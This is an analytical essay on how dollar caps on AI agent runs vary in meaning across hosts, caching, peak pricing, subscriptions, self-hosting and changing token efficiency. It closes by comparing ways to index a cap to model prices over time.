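Hardware affects speed more clearly than it affects price. The three fastest hosts of gpt-oss-120b were Cerebras, SambaNova and Groq, all of which design their own chips. In another comparison by Artificial Analysis, Cerebras produced 1,647 tokens per second, about 30 times as many as the slowest host. But a higher price doesn't guarantee more speed. On OpenRouter, the most expensive V4 Pro offer ran at 78 tokens per second, while another ran at 86 for a third of the price.

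A provider's speed matters when a dollar cap comes with a time limit, as in Video2World. DigitalOcean finishes an average Artificial Analysis task with V4 Pro in 6.7 minutes, while SiliconFlow takes 35.4. Under a half-hour limit, the average task would run out of time at SiliconFlow, even with money left.

Published prices can also be out of date. Merge lists V4 Pro at Together AI for $1.74 input and $3.48 output, which contradicts Maxim's figures. Merge's prices are exactly four times what DeepSeek charged between a 75% cut and August, so they probably belong to the April version. If Maxim is right, a meter using Merge's prices would stop an uncached run about 9% too early.

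### Whether cheap hosts deliver the same quality

A host can save money by storing the model's numbers with fewer bits, which takes less memory but may make the answers less accurate. Artificial Analysis labels DeepInfra's copy of the April version as FP4, meaning 4 bits per number, and SiliconFlow's as FP8, meaning 8 bits. DeepInfra and SiliconFlow were the cheapest of the six hosts it compared, at $0.59 and $0.71 per million tokens with mostly cached input, while Nebius charged $1.93.

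The best direct evidence doesn't suggest cheap hosts are generally worse. In August 2025, Artificial Analysis ran gpt-oss-120b 32 times at each of 11 hosts on problems from AIME, a math competition. Willison reproduced the median scores.

| Host of gpt-oss-120b | Median score on AIME 2025 |
|---|---|
| Cerebras, Nebius, Fireworks, DeepInfra, Novita, Together AI | 93.3% |
| Parasail | 90.0% |
| Groq | 86.7% |
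| Amazon | 83.3% |
| Microsoft Azure | 80.0% |
| Lowest-scoring host | 36.7% |

DeepInfra and Novita tied for the best score, and both are among the three cheapest hosts in Artificial Analysis's later price comparisons. Amazon and Microsoft's Azure scored lower. If two hosts charge the same price and use the same number of tokens, a dollar cap buys about 14% fewer correct answers at a host with Azure's score than at a host with the top score.

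This was one mathematics test on one model, over a year ago, and the hosts may have changed their systems since. Artificial Analysis now publishes an Endpoint Accuracy Index for gpt-oss-120b. It covers tool use, expert-level questions and long documents, and gives each host's score as a percentage of a reference copy's. Anyone changing hosts under a fixed cap should check a measure like this as well as the price.

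### Caching and batch discounts

The price of cached input matters a great deal for agents, and it varies widely between hosts. DeepSeek charges a fiftieth of the normal input price for cached text on V4.1 Flash, a smaller model (Franzen, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts*, 2026). For V4 Pro, the cached price is a thirtieth of the normal one at DeepSeek and a tenth at Baseten, and one host on OpenRouter gives no cache discount.

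The price of cached tokens can change which host is cheapest. DeepInfra's V4 Pro costs $1.36 less per million output tokens than DeepSeek's at peak times, but 5.6 cents more per million cached tokens. DeepSeek is therefore cheaper for an agent that reads more than about 24 cached tokens for each token it writes. GPT-6.1 Sol read about 470 for each token it wrote in *TreasuryQA Bench*. DeepInfra (2026) recommends DeepSeek, or another host with the same cache price, for agents that reread a lot.

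A cache discount applies only when the host still has the text in its cache. On 28 November, OpenRouter had seven standard offers of V4 Pro at $3.96 for output and $1.31 or $1.32 for input. After caching, users paid an average of 21 cents per million input tokens at one of these hosts and $1.01 at another, because the share of input that came from the cache ranged from 87% down to 26%. At those averages, a job with a million input tokens and 10,000 output tokens costs 25 cents at the first host and $1.05 at the second, so $10 covers 40 jobs at the first and nine at the second. Some of this difference may come from the users, since those who send unrelated questions benefit little from a cache. The three hosts with the lowest shares of cached input handled only about 2% of the traffic.

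An agent can lose its cached text mid-task if OpenRouter moves it to another host, for example when the first host fails. The new host then has to process the whole conversation again, so if the conversation is 200,000 tokens long, the next call might cost 26 cents instead of one cent. Users can prevent this by naming the host they want.

Discounts like these help explain why customers pay far less per token than the list prices of leading models. Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*, cites data from Ramp, a company that manages business spending, showing that American businesses paid an average of 68 cents per million tokens in early September, down from $1.15 in March. At those prices, $10 bought 8.7 million tokens in March and 14.7 million in September. Ramp's economist attributes the fall both to price cuts and to customers choosing cheaper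 models, so the price of any one model may have fallen by less.

Hosts also give discounts to customers who can wait. Doubleword takes 25% off for delayed answers and 50% off for batches, which it returns within 24 hours. DeepInfra takes 20% off for its lower-priority Flex service and charges 50% more for priority service.

A batch discount doubles the number of tokens under a cap, but most agents can't use it, because each step depends on the answer to the last one. Twenty sequential calls that each took the full 24 hours would take 20 days. But a user can send separate attempts at one question in a single batch. In the UK AISI tests, ten short runs often did better than one long run for the same number of tokens. At batch prices, a user whose attempts need only one call each could buy twenty for the price of ten.

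### Prices that change overnight or by the hour

DeepSeek originally sold V4 Pro at a temporary discount. Engadget's *DeepSeek's AI models are about to cost four times more* reports that the discount was due to end on 31 May, but that DeepSeek announced in May that it would make the discount permanent. It later raised prices anyway, and DeepSeek (2026) announced that separate peak and off-peak rates would start at 16:00 UTC on 16 August. The Signal (2026), a newsletter, gives the earlier prices as $0.435 for input and $0.87 for output.

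| V4 Pro at DeepSeek | Input / output | Cached input | Tokens for $10, no caching | Tokens for $10, mostly cached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 16 August | $0.435 / $0.87 | $0.0036 | 18.4 million | 56.6 million |
| Since then, off-peak | $0.66 / $1.98 | $0.022 | 10.1 million | 29.0 million |
| Since then, peak | $1.32 / $3.96 | $0.044 | 5.1 million | 14.5 million |

Without caching, a $10 cap therefore bought 45% fewer tokens at off-peak times and 73% fewer at peak times from one day to the next. Agents that reread a lot lost more, because the price of cached input rose the most. Global Times' *DeepSeek raises API prices amid push for healthier commercialization* reports peak-hour increases of 200% for new input, 350% for output and 1,100% for cached input. At DeepSeek's prices, an attempt with GPT-6.1 Sol's mix of tokens from *TreasuryQA Bench* would have cost 1.7 cents before the change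 and 15 cents at peak times after it, nearly nine times as much.

Peak hours are 01:00 to 04:00 and 06:00 to 10:00 UTC from Monday to Friday, or 35 of the 168 hours in a week. They cover most of the working day in Beijing but fall between evening and early morning in New York. If two people tested the same agent during office hours in these cities, with the same cap and the same host, the agent in New York could use twice as many tokens.

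The price can also change during a run. Suppose an agent with a $10 cap spends $2 an hour at off-peak rates. If it starts at 11:00 UTC, it can run for five hours. If it starts at 23:00 on a Monday, it spends $4 in the first two hours. The peak period then begins, its spending doubles to $4 an hour, and it reaches the cap at 02:30, after three and a half hours.

A meter with only one price per model can't account for the difference between peak and off-peak prices, so it either stops off-peak runs when they have spent half the cap or lets peak runs cost twice the cap.

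Less than three weeks before DeepSeek raised the price of V4 Pro, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Luna by 80%. The same dollar cap therefore covered more use of Luna and less use of V4 Pro within the same month. Roytburg reports that Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, mentioned the Luna cut at a conference in September.

Launch discounts sometimes have an end date. According to The Signal, Google introduced Gemini 3.7 Flash in August at $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output, and said both prices would double on 1 January 2027. A $10 cap that buys 6.7 million tokens on 31 December will buy 3.3 million the next day, unless Google changes its plan, as other providers have. Global Times reports that Anthropic called off a price rise for Claude Sonnet 5 that was due in September. DeepSeek changed its peak hours before they took effect. *DeepSeek V4 pricing, verified* (Zieminski, 2026) quotes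 the earlier plan from DeepSeek's documentation, which included weekends.

Some hosts change their discounts within days. On 26 November, one V4 Pro offer on OpenRouter was 81% off its list price of $1.32 for input and $3.96 for output, which brought it to 25 cents and 75 cents. Two days later, what appears to be the same offer was 50% off. The list price had not changed, but $10 now bought 10.1 million tokens there instead of 26.7 million.

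OpenRouter's headline price for a model can change even more, because it comes from a single host's offer and OpenRouter can switch to a different one. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek raises OpenRouter prices on three V4 models* (2026) reported that the output price of V4 Pro rose from $4.44 to $9.50 on 20 November. The automated tracker attributed the rise to DeepSeek, but DeepSeek's own peak rate was $3.96, and an offer at $4.44 was listed again six days later. overfeed.news' *DeepSeek cuts R1 0528 input price, raises V4 Pro input price* (2026) counted 47 price changes in 91 days for the April version. If a meter used these headline prices, the same dollar cap would allow an agent different amounts of work from day to day, even if the host running the model never changed its price.

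### Subscriptions and self-hosted models

Under a flat subscription, the customer pays a monthly fee and can use the model up to some limit. Suppose someone pays $100 a month and runs 200 tasks, each of which would cost $2 at list prices. The cost of one task could be calculated in at least three ways: $0, because it added nothing to the bill; 50 cents, its share of the monthly fee; or $2, the list price of the inference it used.

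Of the three figures, only the list-price one limits how much work the agent does. A $1 cap per task would stop this agent halfway through each task if the meter used list prices, but would never stop it if the meter counted additions to the bill. The 50-cent figure can't be used to stop a run because nobody knows it until the end of the month.

If the meter reads zero, the subscription's usage limit restrains the agent. This limit usually applies to a period, such as a week, rather than to a single task, so one long task could use up the whole allowance. The provider can also raise or lower the allowance, and therefore how much work the agent can do, without changing the monthly fee.

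Roytburg reports that Friar would like to "get us away from token-counting" and have business customers pay only for completed work. A dollar cap would then limit how many results the customer buys. A failed attempt would not count toward the cap, however many tokens the agent used, because the provider would bear the cost.

People who run an open-weight model on their own hardware don't pay for tokens either. In *ScopeAct*, Zhang (2026) tested agents that operate Android phones and counted only the fees for calling models over the internet as the cost of a task. Self-hosted models therefore counted as free, and Zhang states that the figures exclude the cost of the graphics processors that run them. ScopeAct, Zhang's own agent, averaged 10.4 cents per task, while six competing agents that used paid calls averaged between 40 and 86 cents. A 20-cent cap counted the same way would cover an average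 ScopeAct task but stop an average task by any of the six competitors. It would never stop an agent that ran entirely on a self-hosted model, because that agent's counted cost would stay at zero.

The real cost of self-hosting depends on how busy the hardware is. V4 Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters, and Vultr's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813* offers to run it on Nvidia B200 GPUs with 1,440 GB of memory in total. Suppose such a machine costs $32 an hour, a figure chosen only for illustration. The cost per million tokens is then

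32 / (tokens per second × 3,600) × 1,000,000.

A million tokens cost 89 cents if the machine serves many requests at once and processes 10,000 tokens per second, but $8.89 if it processes only 1,000 per second. A $10 cap could therefore buy 11 million tokens on a busy machine or 1.1 million on a quiet one.

To make a dollar cap work on a self-hosted model, an operator could instead charge each task for machine time. At $32 an hour, a task running alone on the machine reaches $10 after just under 19 minutes. Someone who already owns the hardware may see no reason to do this, because an extra task costs them little beyond electricity.

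The operator can also put a made-up token price in the meter's table, such as the price a commercial host charges for the same model. Self-hosted runs would then stop at the same point as paid ones. But outsiders can't easily check that the operator has done this, because no provider sends a bill.

### Discounts and sales below cost

The discounts above all appear in the sellers' price lists or in OpenRouter's records of what customers paid. Claims that AI companies sell inference below cost, such as Nils Lehr's objection that investors pay for part of the price fall, are harder to check because prices alone don't show a company's costs.

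Such claims are uncertain, because DeepSeek's August price increase for V4 Pro fits at least three explanations. The old price may have been below cost, and the increase may have ended the loss. NDTV Profit's *DeepSeek Increases Prices For AI Services By Multiple Times* (2026) reports that DeepSeek said it wanted to "allocate resources more reasonably" and move some work to quieter hours. Wang Peng, a researcher who spoke to Global Times, thought that demand had probably grown and that DeepSeek no longer needed very low prices to attract customers.

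Prices at other hosts offer some evidence, because these companies did not have to pay to train the model. Tom's Hardware's *Deepseek's latest AI model is smarter than ever* notes that other hosts have undercut DeepSeek in the past. On 28 November, the lowest output price for V4 Pro on OpenRouter was $1.74, slightly below DeepSeek's off-peak rate but twice its old price of 87 cents. This could mean that few hosts can afford to sell at the old price, or that they see no need to because they only have to be a little cheaper than DeepSeek. The offer at 81% off was below the old price, but it was brief, and the host may have been losing money on it.

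A user who sets a cap can plan for a launch discount with a published end date. A price that depends on investors' money might last for years or end at short notice, and the user can't tell which. DeepSeek's August increase took effect only a few days after the company announced the new rates.

### Fixing the host, the model and the price

An evaluator could reply that most of these differences disappear if the rules for the cap name one host, one model and one list price. With DeepSeek's peak rates for V4 Pro, for example, the run would stop when

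0.044C + 1.32I + 3.96O = 10,

where C, I and O are millions of cached input, new input and output tokens. The meter would use these rates at every hour of the day, whatever the host actually charged.

With this formula, testers in Beijing and New York would give the agent the same allowance, and promotions, batch discounts and later price changes would no longer affect it. The formula would also work for subscriptions and self-hosted copies. In effect, the cap would become a weighted token limit.

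However, the cap would no longer control the bill. At off-peak times, a run that reached $10 on the meter would cost $5. Worse, at peak times in late August, a user whose meter still used DeepSeek's July prices would have paid about $36 for each uncached run stopped at $10. A user who cares about both the work and the bill needs two limits, one at fixed prices and one at current prices.

The formula fixes the price of a cached token, but the host's system still determines how many tokens come from the cache. If the host keeps text in the cache for less time, C falls, I rises, and the same task reaches the cap sooner. The evaluator could avoid this by charging all input at $1.32. With the mostly cached mix, $10 would then cover 6.3 million tokens instead of 14.5 million, so the cap would need to be about 2.3 times as high to allow the same work.

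A model's name may not identify a single version either. When DeepSeek released version 0813 under the same name, programs that called V4 Pro got the new version automatically. The old prices stayed in force for another four days, so during that time the same host offered a much more capable agent under the same name and at the same list price. The Signal reports that the score on DeepSWE, a coding benchmark, rose from 12.8 to 62.7 and the score on Terminal-Bench 2.1 from 72.1 to 87.9, although nobody had independently confirmed the results at the time. Artificial Analysis has since measured 78.7% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a smaller but still clear improvement.

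The evaluator therefore has to fix the exact version as well, which works only while someone still sells that version. Artificial Analysis already lists the April version of V4 Pro as deprecated, although OpenRouter still had it in late November. With an open-weight model, the evaluator can keep a copy and run it on rented hardware after every host has dropped it. With a proprietary model, the cap becomes meaningless once the developer retires that version.

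## When the same sum buys less

Even with the host, model and price fixed, a dollar cap buys a steady amount of work only if the model keeps using about the same number of tokens for the same job. Data from early 2026 suggest that one model came to do much less work per token within ten weeks, without a price rise like DeepSeek's.

### A price index for AI coding

Bigspin AI's *The Decline of Token-Level Purchasing Power* (2026), by Christopher Potts and colleagues, applies the idea of a consumer price index to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. An ordinary index tracks what a basket of groceries, rent and other goods costs. Bigspin AI's basket contains five products of a coding session:

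- lines of code and documentation that the agent drafts
- lines that the user commits, meaning saves to the project's history
- files that the agent touches
- pull requests, which are bundles of changes submitted for merging into a project
- "knowledge capture", when the agent stores something for later use, such as a plan or a project rule

The price of each product in a given period is

output tokens used in the period / units produced in the period.

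If agents write 2 million output tokens and ship ten pull requests, each pull request takes 200,000 tokens. All five products needed more tokens per pull request in mid-April 2026 than in early February, and on average a token produced about 23% as much work. At that rate, a $5 cap in April paid for as much work as $1.15 had in February, and the user would have needed almost $22 to get what $5 had bought in February.

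Bigspin AI converted tokens to dollars at $75 per million output tokens, which it calls the current list price. Vaughan, who writes about the economics of coding agents, puts that price at $25. If Vaughan is right, the dollar prices in the index are three times what they should be. The percentage fall is the same either way, because Bigspin AI used one rate throughout.

The index also includes a correction for quality. About 90% of the lines committed in the first period were still in the project four days later, compared with 95% in the last, so Bigspin AI adjusted the result by 5%. Without this correction, the final figure would be about 22% instead of 23%.

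A dollar cap also covers input, which the index leaves out. Suppose output made up half of an agent's bill in February, and the input cost of each product did not change. The total cost per product would then have risen by a factor of about 2.7, so a dollar in April would have bought 37% of what it bought in February.

### Possible reasons for the fall

The data come from *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), a collection of real coding sessions from public software projects. The developers chose to record their sessions with a tool from the company Entire. Bigspin AI says it used 5,851 Opus 4.6 sessions from 5 February to 15 April. But *RealSWE* (2026), a study of how people phrase requests to coding agents, gives the same number for a whole SWE-chat snapshot covering several agents, so the index probably uses fewer Opus 4.6 sessions than Bigspin AI says.

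The people in the sample also changed. Entire launched its tool publicly on 10 February, five days after the index begins, and many of the earliest sessions came from Entire's own project. Entire's developers may have used agents more efficiently than the people who joined later, or done work that produced more lines per token.

Users also let agents write more of the code. Baumann and colleagues define vibe coding as sessions in which the agent writes more than 99% of the committed code, and its share of sessions rose from 20% to 40% over about three months. These sessions used about three times as many tokens per committed line as sessions in which the user and agent wrote code together. If the user and agent shared the coding in all other sessions, and every session produced the same number of lines, average tokens per line would have risen by 29%, but the index implies a rise of more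 than 300%.

Harder tasks would also make the index fall. Fixing a subtle bug may take an hour of investigation and change two lines, so those lines look very expensive. Many sessions aren't meant to produce code, and the most common specific request in SWE-chat, at 19% of prompts, is for help understanding existing code. Bigspin AI strongly suspects that a shift from writing code to thinking and explaining is a significant factor, but this is hard to check because SWE-chat includes the reasoning text from only 200 sessions.

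Longer contexts are a weaker explanation for the index but matter a great deal for a dollar cap. According to Willison (2026), Anthropic made a one-million-token context generally available for Opus 4.6 on 13 March, with no extra charge per token for long prompts. Rereading a longer conversation adds input tokens, which the index doesn't count. In Epoch AI's example for the later Opus 5, a request with 100,000 tokens of cached context costs about 8 cents. With 900,000 tokens, the request costs 48 cents, including 45 cents for the cached text. A $1 cap covers 12 of the shorter requests but only two of the longer ones.

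The software around the model changed several times during the period. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says Claude Code's default reasoning effort dropped from high to medium on 4 March and returned to high on 7 April. The default was high in both February and mid-April, so it can't explain the difference between the two.

A bug in Claude Code is a better candidate. From 26 March to 10 April, it kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, which made the model forgetful and repetitive. The deletions also stopped Claude Code from reusing cached text, and Anthropic believes this is why some users reached their usage limits sooner than expected. Under a dollar cap, the repeated work and the uncached input would have used up part of an affected run's budget. But the bug can't explain any fall before 26 March, and Anthropic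 says it did not affect the API, the interface through which other programs call the model.

This evidence doesn't show that Opus 4.6 itself needed four times as many tokens for the same task. Testing that would require running the same tasks with the software and settings of both dates. Bigspin AI says that it doesn't know the full cause and that its result covers only one model for ten weeks. The episode page for a September interview with Potts, TWIML AI's *Do AI Tokenomics Matter More Than Model Benchmarks?* (2026), likewise describes "tokenflation" as a possibility. Still, the same sum bought less for the average user in the sample, and a cap based on February's average spending would probably have been too low for April's sessions.

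### Ord's estimate of hourly costs

A cap can also tighten because people give agents harder work. In the December 2025 essay *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord asks what an agent costs per hour of human work it replaces. If an agent costs $20 to run on a task that takes a person two hours, its hourly cost is $10.

Ord couldn't simply use what METR had spent on its tests. METR wants to know the best a model can do, so it lets agents run until their results level off, and sometimes far beyond that. He instead used a METR chart of the time horizon that several agents reached at each level of spending. If h(x) is the horizon at a cost of x dollars per task, the hourly cost is

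x / h(x).

The ratio of spending to horizon is lowest at what Ord calls the sweet spot. Before that point, 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by more than 10%, and after it by less. The curve has nearly levelled off at what he calls the saturation point, which he sets where 10% more spending lengthens the horizon by only 1%. Ord admits that this threshold is somewhat arbitrary.

| Worker | Hourly cost on easier tasks or at the sweet spot | Hourly cost near the limit |
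|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | $0.40 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $13 (45-minute tasks) | $120 (2-hour tasks) |
| o3 | $40 | $350 (1.5-hour tasks) |
| Human software engineer | $120 | $120 |

By these figures, GPT-5 would cost about $10 for a 45-minute task and $240 for a two-hour one. The longer task takes a person less than three times as long but costs about 25 times as much. A $10 cap would therefore restrict GPT-5 to tasks well below its limit.

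Models with longer horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, both at the sweet spot and at saturation. Ord concludes there is moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially, and that METR's trend partly reflects growth in spending that can't continue. He expects practical use to lag further and further behind the headline horizons.

The evidence that hourly costs have risen over time is weak. Ord read the values off a chart of a few models and neither plotted hourly cost against release date nor calculated a trend line. He also suspects that the costs for OpenAI's models are several times too high because METR estimated them from the prices of an older model, o1. Some agents did not submit answers until the last moment, which makes it harder to see where their curves level off. The steep rise within each model's curve is better supported, since a wrong token price moves the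 whole curve sideways without changing its shape.

### Redwood Research's reply

Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, disputed the trend in 2026. It compared the cost of an agent's successful runs with what a person would charge for the same work. At a model's 50% time horizon, successful runs cost roughly 3% as much as human labour, and this share had not risen as horizons grew longer.

At Ord's $120 an hour, 3% is $3.60, far below the $120 he gives for GPT-5 on two-hour tasks. Much of the gap probably comes from how failures are counted. Suppose, for illustration, that five of ten two-hour tasks succeed at $7.20 each, or 3% of the human price, and the other five fail at $200 each. Including the failures, the total is $1,036, or $207 per success, which is 86% of the human price.

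In this example, a $20 cap would reduce the cost per success to about $27 without losing any successes, but only if every successful run fits under the cap. If a few of them need $50, the cap stops those too, and a typical cost of 3% doesn't show how many there are.

Redwood Research's figure is therefore a better guide to what a useful run costs, while Ord's shows how much someone has to be willing to spend to get a model's best results. Neither figure is enough to determine what an agent costs on ordinary work. METR's tasks have clear instructions and a way to check the result, but in SWE-chat users interrupted the agent or objected to its work on about half of their prompts. An agent that has to find out what the user wants can spend a lot on approaches the user then rejects.

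Failures become even more expensive beyond the 50% horizon. Stakenborg (2026), in *Agent Economics*, built a rough model in which the cost of a success grows exponentially with the length of the task, while the human cost grows in proportion to it. It uses Ord's idea that an agent has a half-life, the task length over which its chance of success halves. In a simple version, if each attempt costs a share c of the human price, a task of n half-lives costs

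c × 2ⁿ

of the human price per success. With c at 3% and failures as expensive as successes, the agent costs 6% of the human price at one half-life and 96% at five. A tenfold price fall moves the break-even point only from about five half-lives to just over eight. Stakenborg concludes that cheaper inference can't shift the limit much and that reliability matters far more. (Stakenborg published an updated version a day later, after a comment from Ord.)

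### Cheaper tasks and more expensive limits

Even if Redwood Research is right that AI costs a constant share of what a human would, a fixed dollar cap becomes more restrictive for the hardest work, because the dollar cost grows with the length of the task. Ord gives the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.1 as two hours, and Baumann and colleagues cite a METR figure of 12 hours from early 2026. If human labor costs $120 an hour and the AI costs 3% of that, a successful run costs $7.20 at the two-hour horizon and $43.20 at the 12-hour horizon.

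Meanwhile, the two-hour task gets cheaper. The next table shows what happens if the two models are one year apart and the price of a given task falls fivefold over that year, which is at the slower end of the range of price declines for short questions.

| Task | Cost with the first model | Cost a year later | What a $10 cap covers a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two hours | $7.20 | $1.44 | Almost 7 successful runs |
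| Twelve hours | Beyond the 50% horizon | $43.20 | 23% of one successful run |

A $10 cap is now five times looser for the two-hour task but far too small for the 12-hour task, the hardest that the new model can complete with a 50% success rate. Ord and Redwood Research disagree about how fast the cost of the hardest task rises. If Ord is right that the hourly cost rises too, the 12-hour task costs more than $43.20 and the cap falls even further short. Gundlach and colleagues also found on benchmarks that the cost of a given task fell while the cost of the hardest tasks rose.

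Spending data are consistent with this but don't prove it. In June, Fortune (2026) reported that spending on language models had risen even though token prices had fallen by more than 90% since 2023. One economist attributed this to the Jevons paradox, in which a lower price increases use so much that total spending rises. In September, Fortune (2026) reported that another measure, Silicon Data's LLM Expenditure Index, had started to fall. Citadel Securities, a trading firm, attributed the fall to a split between frontier AI, which only a few technology-heavy companies can afford, and the everyday AI that everyone else uses.

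### How people respond to a cap that has become too tight

When a cap becomes too tight, it first stops the longest runs, including some that were about to succeed. The money already spent on them is lost unless the agent can resume or has already produced something useful.

The agent may also waste money trying to fit within the limit. In the forum post *Opus 4.6 output just got capped to 64k since last night*, a user of Antigravity, Google's coding software, reported that the software had apparently halved the number of tokens Opus 4.6 could write in one response. On tasks it used to finish, the model wrote a full answer, hit the limit, and tried again until it produced a cut-down version. This is one person's account of a token limit, but under a dollar cap each failed attempt would also have used up part of the budget.

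Companies often respond by switching to cheaper models. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that talked with more than 50 business customers, found that employers now commonly set AI budgets, from $250 to tens of thousands of dollars a month. Some had chosen cheaper default models or switched off premium ones. Their employees stretched their allowance by moving some work to a separate Microsoft Copilot subscription that the budget did not cover.

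The Pragmatic Engineer's *The Pulse* describes a software company with more than 10,000 employees whose coding tool defaults to Claude Sonnet. Developers who prefer the more expensive Opus have to select it again each time they start the tool. This saves money on routine work while still letting developers use Opus for hard problems. A strict cap doesn't allow extra spending for hard problems. If only Opus can do a task and the cap is too low for it to finish, switching to Sonnet won't help because Sonnet will fail at the task.

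The other response is to raise the limit. In *I think Anthropic and OpenAI have found product-market fit*, Willison discusses a report that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget within a few months, mostly on Claude Code. He considers such stories overblown. He argues that Claude Code only became really good in November 2025, so it is no surprise that a budget from that year was too small. On this view, Uber's budget ran out because the tool had become worth using much more, and a larger budget would be reasonable.

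Raising the per-task cap for a hard task usually raises it for easy tasks as well. In the example above, an operator who wants the 12-hour task done might raise the cap from $10 to $50. The agent can then also spend $50 on a two-hour task, enough for 34 successful runs at $1.44 each. If the operator meant the $10 cap to restrain the agent as well as limit spending, that restraint is now much weaker on every task the agent could already do.

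The higher cap may also stay in place after the reason for it is gone. If an operator raised a cap in early April because of Claude Code's bug, complaints would have stopped after the fix on 10 April, leaving the operator no pressing reason to lower the cap again. Users are much less likely to report a cap that has become too generous than one that stops their work.

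## Tying the cap to a reference model

In the fifteenth century, an Oxford college made its fellows give up their posts if they had £5 a year from inherited land or a permanent pension. In *Chronicon preciosum* (1707), the clergyman William Fleetwood asked whether that limit should still apply. The book, written as a letter to an Oxford student, collects English prices for corn and other goods over 600 years. Fleetwood concluded that a fellow with £5 a year could keep his post with a clear conscience, because money had lost so much value since the college wrote its statutes.

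The college's limit had become stricter over time, whereas dollar caps on AI tasks have mostly become looser, so a cap has to shrink to stay as strict as it originally was. How much it should shrink depends on which price it follows.

### Three ways to restate a cap

Suppose an evaluator chose a cap of B dollars when some reference price stood at p₀. If that price is now p₁, the restated cap is

B × p₁ / p₀.

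The evaluator could use any of these as the reference price:

- the list price of a named reference model
- the lowest price of any model that scores at least as well as the reference model on a chosen test, which is the fixed-capability price
- a hedonic index, which uses regression to estimate how prices have changed for models of the same quality

A named model can cost far more than the cheapest model that performs as well. Epoch AI lists GPT-3 at $60 per million tokens in November 2021 and $20 in September 2022. In March 2023, OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo cost $2 per million tokens and scored 68.0% on the MMLU exam, compared with GPT-3's 43.9%. A $10 cap set in November 2021 and tied to GPT-3's price would have dropped to $3.33 in September 2022 and stayed there until OpenAI changed that price again. If the cap had been tied to the cheapest model that at least matched GPT-3's score, it would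 have dropped to 33 cents in March 2023 and to about one cent by October 2024.

The 33-cent cap pays for the same 167,000 tokens as the original $10 cap, but from a model that scores 24 points higher. So tying the cap to the cheapest model that meets the reference score still leaves the user better off whenever that model exceeds the score.

If the agent runs on the reference model itself, tying the cap to that model's list price works very well. The cap becomes a token limit, much like a meter with fixed prices. A $10 cap tied to GPT-5.6 Luna would have fallen to $2 when OpenAI cut Luna's price by 80% on 30 July 2026, and still paid for the same number of tokens.

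Tying the cap to a reference model can defeat the aim of keeping the agent's token allowance steady if the agent runs on a different model. Suppose the evaluator ties the $10 cap to DeepSeek V4 Pro while the agent uses Luna. DeepSeek raised its prices seventeen days after the Luna price cut, which would have raised the cap to about $18 even at off-peak rates. The agent would then have had nine times as many tokens as in July.

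### How Zhu's index works

Zhu, of the Oxford Internet Institute, collected prices that can be used to compare the three methods on the same market. The data include 21,024 list prices for 3,208 text and code models from 86 providers, mostly from archived copies of pricing pages. Each is a blended price that does not account for caching, batch discounts or private contracts.

Zhu also needed a measure of quality, so each model gets a capability score, θ, estimated from results on 64 benchmarks. The equation is

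logit(result) = a(θ − d) + error,

where d is the benchmark's difficulty and a is how sharply it separates strong models from weak ones. No benchmark covers every model. Zhu therefore used ten "anchor" benchmarks, which had results for both older and newer models, to put all the models on one scale.

Zhu had both prices and capability scores for 500 models, and used them to fit

log(price) = α + βθ + δ + error,

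where δ has a separate value for each month. The coefficient β measures how much more a more capable model costs, and the changes in δ trace how prices moved for models of the same capability. Zhu fitted the equation over 13 months at a time because β itself was changing.

The alternative is a matched-model index, which tracks the price of each model already on sale and averages the changes. Tying the cap to this index is like tying it to one named model, but with many reference models. A new model doesn't affect the index until its second month, when there is an earlier price to compare with.

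Suppose a new model launches at $10 per million tokens, the same price as an existing model that is one standard deviation less capable. Neither price has moved, so the matched-model index records no change. In Zhu's main estimate, the median β is 0.56, which means an extra standard deviation of capability goes with a price about 75% higher. A model as capable as the new one would previously have cost about $17.50, so the hedonic index records the $10 launch as a 43% fall and averages it with the changes for other models.

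From January 2025 to July 2026, the matched-model index fell by 0.07 a year in log price, or about 7%. The main hedonic index fell by 0.51 a year, or about 40%, with a 95% interval from 0.11 to 0.89. Zhu's alternative estimates range from 0.34 to 0.89, depending on the treatment of errors in θ and the choice of anchor benchmarks.

All of the decline in hedonic prices came from better models. The average list price of the models on sale rose by 0.07 a year, but their average capability rose by about one and a half standard deviations over the 18 months. Once a model was on sale, its price rarely changed much.

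The fall was also very uneven. February and September 2025 account for half of it, and in both months nearly all the movement came from models that were new to the index. OpenAI's GPT-5 nano accounts for 43% of the September drop. Over the first seven months of 2026, the index rose by a net 0.05, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.28. Zhu warns that a rate from such a short and uneven period can't be used to forecast later prices.

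### A $10 cap from January 2025

To restate a $10 cap from January 2025 for July 2026, a period of a year and a half, the evaluator calculates

10 × e^(−1.5r),

where r is the yearly fall in log price. The table includes two estimates from Zhu's data for the cheapest-match method, which follow the lowest price among models above a fixed level of capability. The last row uses the 13-fold yearly fall in cost per task that Emberson and Roodman estimated.

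| What the cap follows | Yearly fall in log price | $10 cap in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Matched models | 0.07 | $9.00 |
| Hedonic index, slowest estimate | 0.34 | $6.00 |
| Hedonic index, main estimate | 0.51 | $4.65 |
| Hedonic index, fastest estimate | 0.89 | $2.63 |
| Cheapest model above the median capability of January 2025 | 0.46 | $5.02 |
| Cheapest model above the 75th percentile of January 2025 | 0.84 | $2.84 |
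| Cost per task, if it falls 13-fold a year | 2.56 | $0.21 |

An evaluator would have cut the cap by a dollar using matched models, or by 98% using the 13-fold rate. If the 13-fold rate is right for the agent's tasks, a $4.65 cap lets the agent do about 22 times as much work as the evaluator intended. If the main hedonic estimate is right, a 21-cent cap gives it less than a twentieth of the intended allowance.

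The rates of 0.51 and 13-fold can both be correct. Emberson and Roodman tracked the cheapest way to complete a task since 2023, while Zhu estimated the price per token across the whole market, including expensive models, starting in 2025.

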